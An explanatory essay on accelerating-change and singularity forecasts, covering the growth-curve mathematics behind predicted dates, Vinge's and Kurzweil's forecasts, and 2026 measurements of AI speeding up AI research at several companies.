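# Accelerating Change, the Technological Singularity and the Predicted Turning Point of 2012

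## How a growth curve can point to a date

Accelerating change is the thesis that technology changes faster over time because each advance speeds the next. Many who hold it expect the process to end in a singularity, a break in history after which present trends are no longer a guide to the future, usually brought about by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the best-known versions of the idea, but neither named 2012. That year came from the writer Terence McKenna, whose mathematical curve of history ended on 21 December 2012, at about the same time as a cycle of the Maya calendar.

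The arithmetic behind such dates is short. It also yields a precise year far more readily than the evidence usually justifies.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings of "singularity" and reduced them to three main ones: ever faster technological change, a horizon beyond which forecasts fail, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines cause a rapid rise in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gave each meaning a modest claim and a strong one.

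The modest claim about accelerating change is that people underestimate future change by expecting only about as much as they have lived through. The strong claim is that progress follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. On the horizon view, minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from the present. The strong version is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it did. On the intelligence explosion view, intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process meets physical limits.

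Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims contradict one another, although the modest ones support one another. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, denies both that there is a horizon and that such machines would change the pace. Only the strong claim about accelerating change directly yields a calendar year. An intelligence explosion gives at most a duration, counted from the day somebody builds the first suitable machine, and the horizon gives neither a date nor a duration. Sandberg adds that historical data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor refute the horizon and the explosion.

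Accelerating change is the oldest of these ideas. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the historian Henry Adams used the world's coal output to measure social movement and estimated that output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. He started from 30,000 horsepower in 1905, halved it for each decade back, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no figures for the centuries before 1800, so he assumed a rate and left statisticians to correct it. He supposed that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power", but he also allowed that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth".

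Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word "singularity" to this subject in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician. He recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam gave the idea one sentence, without proposing a mechanism or date or mentioning thinking machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge interpreted von Neumann as meaning ordinary progress, and instead made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea.

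The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of "singularity", between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but that date does not follow from his argument.

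### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. If N is the quantity and r its growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN, and so N = N₀e^(rt)

where N₀ is the starting amount. The quantity doubles every 0.69/r years, for as long as the rule holds. Adams's coal grew this way. Nothing on the curve sets one year apart from another: the "knee" that people see in a plot of exponential growth moves when they change the scale of the axis. To get a date, a forecaster has to add a threshold L from outside, which the curve crosses after (1/r) ln(L/N₀) years. If computing power doubles every two years, a level 1,000 times the present one is about 20 years away, and a level 10,000 times the present one about 27. The forecast is then only as good as the reason for choosing that level, for instance an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain.

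Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. The simplest case is

dN/dt = aN², and so N = C/(T − t)

with C = 1/a. As the time t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The doubling time is (T − t)/2, half of whatever time is left: a century before T the quantity needs fifty years to double, then twenty-five, then twelve and a half. T is the finite-time singularity, and here the forecaster needs no threshold. The percentage growth rate at any moment equals 1/(T − t), so if the curve is right a single figure is enough to find the date. Growth of 2 percent a year puts T fifty years ahead. A 1960 equation for world population, which pointed to 13 November 2026, works in nearly this way.

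Whether a growth curve points to a date, and which date, depends on the exponent φ in the general rule dN/dt = gNᵠ, which Sandberg discusses. Growth is exponential when φ is 1, and N reaches infinity at a finite date whenever φ is greater than 1. A quantity now growing at 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years if φ = 2, in 100 if φ = 1.5, in 500 if φ = 1.1, and never if φ = 1. Showing that growth is speeding up is therefore not enough to predict a date. A forecaster also has to know how strongly the growth rate responds to size, and historical data are rarely good enough to settle that.

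Some accelerating curves point to no date because they never go to infinity in finite time. Sandberg gives two equations that differ only in one small term. Both quantities start at N = 1 and grow at the same rate at first. In the first equation the proportional growth rate is 1 + log N, which gives N = exp(eᵗ − 1), a very steep curve that stays finite at every moment. In the second the rate is 1 + (log N)², which gives N = exp(tan t) and goes to infinity at t ≈ 1.57. At t = 1 the first curve is ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7, but by t = 1.5 it has reached 33 and the second 1.3 million. An observer at t = 1 trying to predict which curve would go to infinity might well pick the wrong one.

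A logistic curve is S-shaped. It follows

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the limit at which growth stops. While N is small beside K the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is for practical purposes exponential. Suppose two quantities, one with a limit of 1,000 and one with a limit of 1,000,000, have each grown from 1 to 10. Their growth rates now differ by about 1 percent, less than the error in most historical data, yet one of them will end up a thousand times larger than the other. Knowledge might follow such a curve, Sandberg suggests, if there is only a finite stock of useful facts about nature and each new one is harder to find.

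Growth on a logistic curve is fastest at the halfway point, when N = K/2, and a few writers have called that moment the "singularity". This is an odd use of the word, since change slows down afterward. Yudkowsky objected that the definition comes with no argument for why that moment should matter.

### Dates from shrinking intervals

Many forecasters start from a list of events instead of a measured quantity. They note that the gaps between the events get shorter and ask where this leads. Suppose the most recent gap lasted d years and ended in year t, and each later gap lasts q times as long as the one before it, with q between 0 and 1. The gaps still to come last dq, dq², dq³ and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their sum is finite:

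dq + dq² + dq³ + … = dq/(1 − q)

If each interval between events is q times as long as the one before, with q less than 1, and the latest event came in year t, d years after the previous one, then all the remaining events fall before the year t + dq/(1 − q). Hyperbolic growth fits this pattern because each doubling takes half as long as the one before (q = 1/2). In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time (q = 1), so the sum of the intervals has no limit.

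For an invented example, let the last gap be 40 years long and let it end in 2000. If each gap is half the one before, the rest of the series takes another 40 years and closes in 2040. Other values of q give other dates:

| q | Years still to run | Limit of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 33 | 2033 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 2040 |
| 0.55 | 49 | 2049 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 2160 |
| 0.85 | 227 | 2227 |
| 0.90 | 360 | 2360 |

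Near q = 0.5, a change of 0.05 in q moves the date by less than a decade, but between 0.85 and 0.90 the same change moves it by 133 years. A list of five or six events, some with disputed dates, is rarely enough to determine q that precisely.

The formula can also be used to find the ratio that makes the series end in a chosen year. For any future year D, that ratio is q = (D − t)/(D − t + d). In the example above, q = 12/52, or about 0.23, gives 2012. Someone who favours a particular year can therefore always calculate a ratio that produces it, and then look for events that match.

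Gerald Hawkins's "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in how humans see the world, are a real example of the method. In Hawkins's equation, which Sandberg reproduces, each gap is a quarter of the one before, and the two most recent past steps fall in 1543 and 1926. This gives d = 383 and q = 0.25, so the series converges in 2053. With q = 0.2 it would have converged in about 2022, and with q = 0.3 it would converge in 2090. Hawkins had only five data points, which Sandberg noted with an exclamation mark.

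Adams had tried something similar much earlier. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he proposed that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the length of the previous phase, measured in years. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams noticed that if the Mechanical Phase lasted a hundred years longer, the end would come in about 2025, and he called the difference to the length of the last phase negligible. That phase would last four and a half years instead of four, but the end date would move by more than a century.

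A worse fault in his rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a reader who counted in months would give the Electric Phase 60 months, or five years, and end it in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay.

The same sum turns up in the theory of the intelligence explosion. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as humans take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. The times halve because each doubling is assumed to need the same amount of work as the last. If each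 one needed 1.8 times as much, q would be 0.9 and the series would take twenty years. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years and there would be no speed explosion. The four years begin when machines reach human level, and the argument doesn't include a date for that.

Current forecasts are sensitive in the same way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. One of its parameters sets whether the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles at a steady pace or ever faster, and so plays much the same role as q above. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

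### What the infinity means

No population, economy or computer can become infinite. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop a speed explosion short of its mathematical limit, but he thinks machines might far exceed human ability before then. Some economists rule out in advance any equation for knowledge that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them as marking where the theory no longer applies. A growth equation may likewise describe the past and the near future accurately but fail later.

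Sandberg's defence justifies using the equation, but not treating its date as a forecast of an event. If N = C/(T − t) fits the data up to now, something must make the formula fail by T, but the formula doesn't show what. Growth might jump to a new regime, as believers in a singularity expect, or it might slow down and level off, or collapse. The formula can also fail before T, and without any dramatic event. Sandberg notes that world population has not followed the hyperbola fitted to it since 1970, more than half a century before the year in which the curve reaches infinity.

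## Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, an annotated list of his own writings, he calls a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made the full argument ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored.

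*The Coming Technological Singularity* opens with Vinge's prediction that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. Counted from March 1993, the thirty years ended in March 2023. Later in the paper, Vinge gave a wider range. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He did not say how likely the event was to fall outside that range. The range includes 2012, but Vinge did not single out that year.

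### Four routes and one hardware curve

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arrive in four ways. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" together as a superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

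Vinge suspected that building up from human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than creating AI from nothing, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He proposed chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, among other projects, and thought the Internet might bring about the singularity first.

This breadth makes the forecast harder to check. Vinge remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. If the person and workstation together count as a single intelligence, the predicted event had arguably happened before he wrote. The forecast can be clearly tested only on a stricter reading, such as one that requires I. J. Good's machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.

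Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement in computer hardware that the roboticist Hans Moravec had charted, because every route to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depends largely on better computers. He also needed a threshold, the power of a human brain, and experts disagreed widely about it. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which might make the gap a factor of ten billion.

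If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, so hardware would match the brain in about 2012 or about 2058. With a doubling time of 18 months, the dates are 2007 and 2042. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain before they became self-aware. His window therefore depends on a mid-range guess about the brain's computing power and on an allowance for programming that he didn't quantify.

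### Why events should speed up and forecasts fail

Vinge's case for a sudden change starts from an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action, and Vinge thought this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. They would also work on their own successors, "on a still-shorter time scale".

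Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", but steps that keep getting shorter fit the hyperbolic pattern better. Such steps require a stronger assumption than exponential growth does about how each advance affects the next.

Vinge gave a separate argument for why forecasting would break down. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. People trying to predict strongly superhuman minds would be in the dog's position. He thought science fiction writers had already met this problem, because their careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe, and much sooner than they had once supposed.

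The analogy does not show that we can predict nothing about the world after the singularity. Someone who cannot follow a superior mind's reasoning may still predict some of its behaviour, for instance from the competition for resources that any organism or machine faces. Vinge made a milder claim in a conference talk in September 2005, saying that the world after the singularity would be intrinsically less predictable than the one before. He added that the mathematical metaphor did not require anything to become infinite.

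The essay also listed signs that people should see on the way. Automation would replace jobs at higher and higher levels, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Vinge thought the time an idea took to spread had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that this might reflect his own failing imagination. He thought the event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

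### What would count against the forecast

Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. If they were right, or if neurons were as powerful as the minority at the workshop supposed, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work that further progress required. People would then have very powerful machines but no way to improve them. He thought they would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress.

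That symptom did not appear on schedule, as the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling through the 2000s. This removes one reason to doubt the forecast, but it does little to show that intelligence follows from hardware.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge shifted his worry to software. He suggested a law under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, and going from a thousand times some starting level of power to a million times that level would only double what the software could do. Signs of such a software failure would include large software projects that collapse, demand for hardware that falls behind supply, and programs too weak to help design radically better machines. He also said a catastrophe might come first. He concluded that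 the singularity was far from certain but was the most likely future without a catastrophe.

In the same talk he distinguished a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Only a soft takeoff would leave a record that anyone could measure while it was happening, so the distinction affects how his forecast can be tested.

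### The feedback argument step by step

Vinge took the core of his argument from Good. It has five steps:

1. People build machines that do AI research at least as well as the people who built them.
2. These machines speed up AI research.
3. Faster research produces better machines sooner.
4. Each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.
5. Nothing else stops the process until machines are far beyond human ability.

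The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If it fails, machines may still do all the research and do it well, but there will be no runaway acceleration. Vinge gave little argument for this step and left sceptics to explain why it might fail. He wrote that "there seems no reason" why progress would not produce more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales.

Suppose that each doubling of the machines' ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Suppose also that each doubling takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling then takes as long as the one before, multiplied by the factor by which the work grew and divided by 1.5.

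| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 40 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.8 times | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 89 |

If the work needed for each doubling rises by a factor of 1.2, the intervals between doublings shrink, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 60 months. At a factor of 1.5, the intervals stay the same and growth is exponential. At 1.8, growth slows even though the machines keep getting better at research. In all three cases, the machines do research about 7.6 times as fast after five doublings as at the start. The amount by which AI speeds up research therefore isn't enough to show whether a runaway has begun.

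Bottlenecks make the fourth step harder to satisfy. An AI researcher needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take time and use scarce computers. If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole only 3.6 times as fast, and doing the rest instantly would make it only five times as fast. Each further doubling of ability therefore helps less, so a process that begins in the top row of the table can end up in the bottom one.

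In *My picture of the present in AI*, one forecaster estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast, so much of the engineering speed-up may not carry over to overall progress.

The usual reply is that researchers can partly make up for a scarce input by using more thinking time to choose experiments more carefully or find cheaper ways to run them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which people need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they had spent half their time on code, even instant code could at most double their output. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, so the proportions were not fixed. Under Kwa's model, coding might have become at least 23 times as fast while other work held researchers back, or it might have sped up less while the additional code was very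 useful. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a less restrictive rule in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so nine times as much labour gives three times the progress, and there is no ceiling. Present data can hardly settle whether the rule still holds when labour has grown a hundredfold and the supply of computers has not.

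### Evidence from inside the AI companies

By late 2026 researchers could test parts of the argument on the companies that build AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central result, that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in an earlier period starting in March 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

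The figure varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a value of 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

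Outsiders can't fully check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra calculated that a doubled pace of progress would imply a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Anthropic's models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall pace. By the square-root rule, that takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimated a factor of four to nine, then raised it to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic employees informally reported a factor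 of about twelve.

This calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. With equal contributions and the square-root rule, an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies only about 3.2 times the labour. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies 1.4 to 23 times the labour.

One point in Cotra's reasoning supports feedback. If discoveries keep getting harder, a doubled pace will not last unless research labour grows faster than it used to. Anthropic's human workforce cannot grow that fast, so AI would have to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. However, the pace itself would have to keep rising to show a runaway.

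Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models rule out a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old trend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) A lasting change to a faster but steady pace would still fit the data. Mowshowitz and Cotra both note that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement or superintelligence less than a year away, but this assumes compounding, which is still in dispute. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence for the assumption, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

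Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a year of progress must equal two years at the earlier baseline, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected of later models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing is an informed forecast by people with access to private data, and it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that the runaway is already under way.

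The company's earlier measurements were close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not.

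OpenAI instead measured the share of research tasks that its agents finished without human help, and published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had chosen which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so some of the rise may come from better choices about what to hand over.

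Success also varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed on 75 percent of tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Research needs every kind of task, so the weakest results matter more than the average suggests. The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 agent workdays per day, eleven times as much as before, but this figure measures only activity. Researchers criticised the agents' judgment about what to investigate, although they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to find key ideas behind the GPT-6.2 Astra model.

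By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

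A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if conditions changed quickly, or if AI took over work that people would otherwise have done without raising the overall pace. An index tracked over time is stronger evidence about acceleration than an executive's remark.

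Evidence from one company now directly supports the second and third steps of the feedback argument, though with large error bars, and the fourth step is still unresolved. So far the change has taken months or years and has been measurable, which resembles Vinge's soft takeoff more than his hard one.

### How much of the window remains

In early December 2026, a little over four years remained in Vinge's 2005–2030 window. No machine surpassed the best humans at every intellectual activity, so superhuman intelligence in the strict sense had not arrived. AI had surpassed them in some fields, most visibly in mathematics, where it had solved famous open problems.

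Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but these results in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while results in much of AI research take longer to check and are less certain.

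The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation may be a harder standard than Vinge's, since a superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before machines took over all work, so Erdil's median doesn't by itself put the singularity outside Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

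## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the year 2045

Vinge gave a twenty-five-year range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text recognition and speech synthesis, predicts the singularity for a single year, 2045, based on exponential growth in computing. His choice of threshold affects the date about as much as the growth curve does.

### Two feedback loops

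In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design better ones. In another feedback loop, people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially, which he called "double" exponential growth.

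His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points curved upward. Kurzweil calculated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Five successive technologies produced this growth: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed its own S-curve, and when one neared its limit, another took over. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

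The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing in use, N × V. If spending grows at the rate n, then

dW/dt = ke^(nt)W, and so W = W₀ exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

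where k is a constant. This is the same kind of curve as Sandberg's exp(eᵗ − 1). Kurzweil acknowledged that it stays finite: mathematically there is no rupture, and the singularity only looks like one to people with present-day minds. (The solution he printed is slightly wrong. Its exponent grows with the square of time, which is not double exponential growth, although the curve he fitted to the data is.)

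The model assumes that discoveries don't get harder, so a given amount of computing adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did early on. If discoveries do get harder, so that W on the right-hand side becomes Wᵠ with φ below 1, knowledge settles into ordinary exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5 and spending grows by 10 percent a year, knowledge grows by a steady 20 percent a year. The double exponential therefore needs the same kind of assumption as the fourth step of Vinge's feedback argument, that progress outruns the growing difficulty of further progress.

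### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He didn't show his calculation, but a simple sum reproduces the result. If the rate doubles at the start of each decade and stays constant until the next, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives a century of progress in the first 25 years, matching the essay. It also gives 20 years of progress for the whole 20th century, the figure Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

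If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total falls to about 14,800 years. The doubling time affects the total far more. If the rate doubles every twenty years, the stepwise sum is only 1,240 years of progress for the century.

The doubling time is also hard to check because there is no standard unit of progress. Kurzweil inferred it from the shrinking time between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, which he also plotted on a "countdown" chart of milestones. In his account, these intervals halve every decade, so the number of shifts per year grows exponentially and the series has no end date. It would have one if each interval were half as long as the one before.

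### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

The dates start from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data on computers. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y is

10^[6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11]

This gives about 2.5 billion for 2000. The doubling time is about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045.

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula reaches that level late in 2023. He multiplied the estimate by ten billion people to get the capacity of all humanity, which the formula reaches in 2049. His projections from 2000 onward also assumed that the kind of calculation a brain performs would cost at least 100 times less than conventional computing.

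In the 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. Based on hardware alone, human-level AI would therefore arrive well before 2029, and the remaining years allow time to develop the software. Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and engineers to use these to build machines of human intelligence by the end of the decade.

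Kurzweil argued that the software would be ready because the resolution of brain scans and the volume of brain data were doubling about every year. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that he never converted this growth into a number of years or compared it with the growth of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding it. Linden argued that data on the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

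The year 2045 requires a further assumption. AI Impacts reconstructs the argument from the book as follows:

1. By about 2030, the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A trillion dollars contains a billion such sums, so each year's new computers perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together.
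3. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. Kurzweil counts this as a profound and disruptive transformation, and so as the singularity.

The factor of a billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. Kurzweil gave no reason why a billion times human capacity should transform the world when an amount equal to human capacity, or a million times it, would not. On his curve, a threshold of a million would move the date seven years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion would move it about six years later. AI Impacts suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already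 have happened.

The date also relies heavily on the claim that growth speeds up. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, by 2030. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then take 23 doublings in 15 years, or one every eight months. If computing power per dollar kept doubling once a year, it would reach that level in 2053.

### How far the dates move

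Kurzweil acknowledged that some estimates of the brain's computing power were 100 times lower than his. He argued that even large errors would shift his dates by only a few years, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. This is true if the doublings come quickly. The table shows when $1,000 would buy various amounts of computing, with every calculation starting from the formula's value for 2000.

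| Doubling time | 10¹⁴ (low brain estimate) | 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's estimate) | 10¹⁸ (high estimate) | 10²⁶ (the 2045 threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula | 2017 | 2023 | 2029 | 2049 |
| 1 year | 2015 | 2022 | 2029 | 2055 |
| 18 months | 2023 | 2033 | 2043 | 2083 |
| 2 years | 2031 | 2044 | 2057 | 2110 |

If the estimate of the brain's computing capacity is off by a factor of 100, the predicted date for matching a single brain moves by about six years under Kurzweil's formula, or by 13 years if computing power doubles every two years. The assumed doubling time matters more, especially for the distant threshold, which comes six decades later if the doubling time stays at two years instead of shrinking.

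*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the twentieth anniversary of the book, compared Kurzweil's forecast for computing with data he collected for his 2024 sequel. According to the forecast, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but it bought about 100 times less. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, that is a doubling about every 18 months, slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001. The figures are rough, but they are evidence against a growth rate that keeps rising. At the same pace, computing would not reach the 2045 threshold until the 2080s. The essay predicts even less growth, with $1,000 buying at most about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, one ten-millionth of the threshold.

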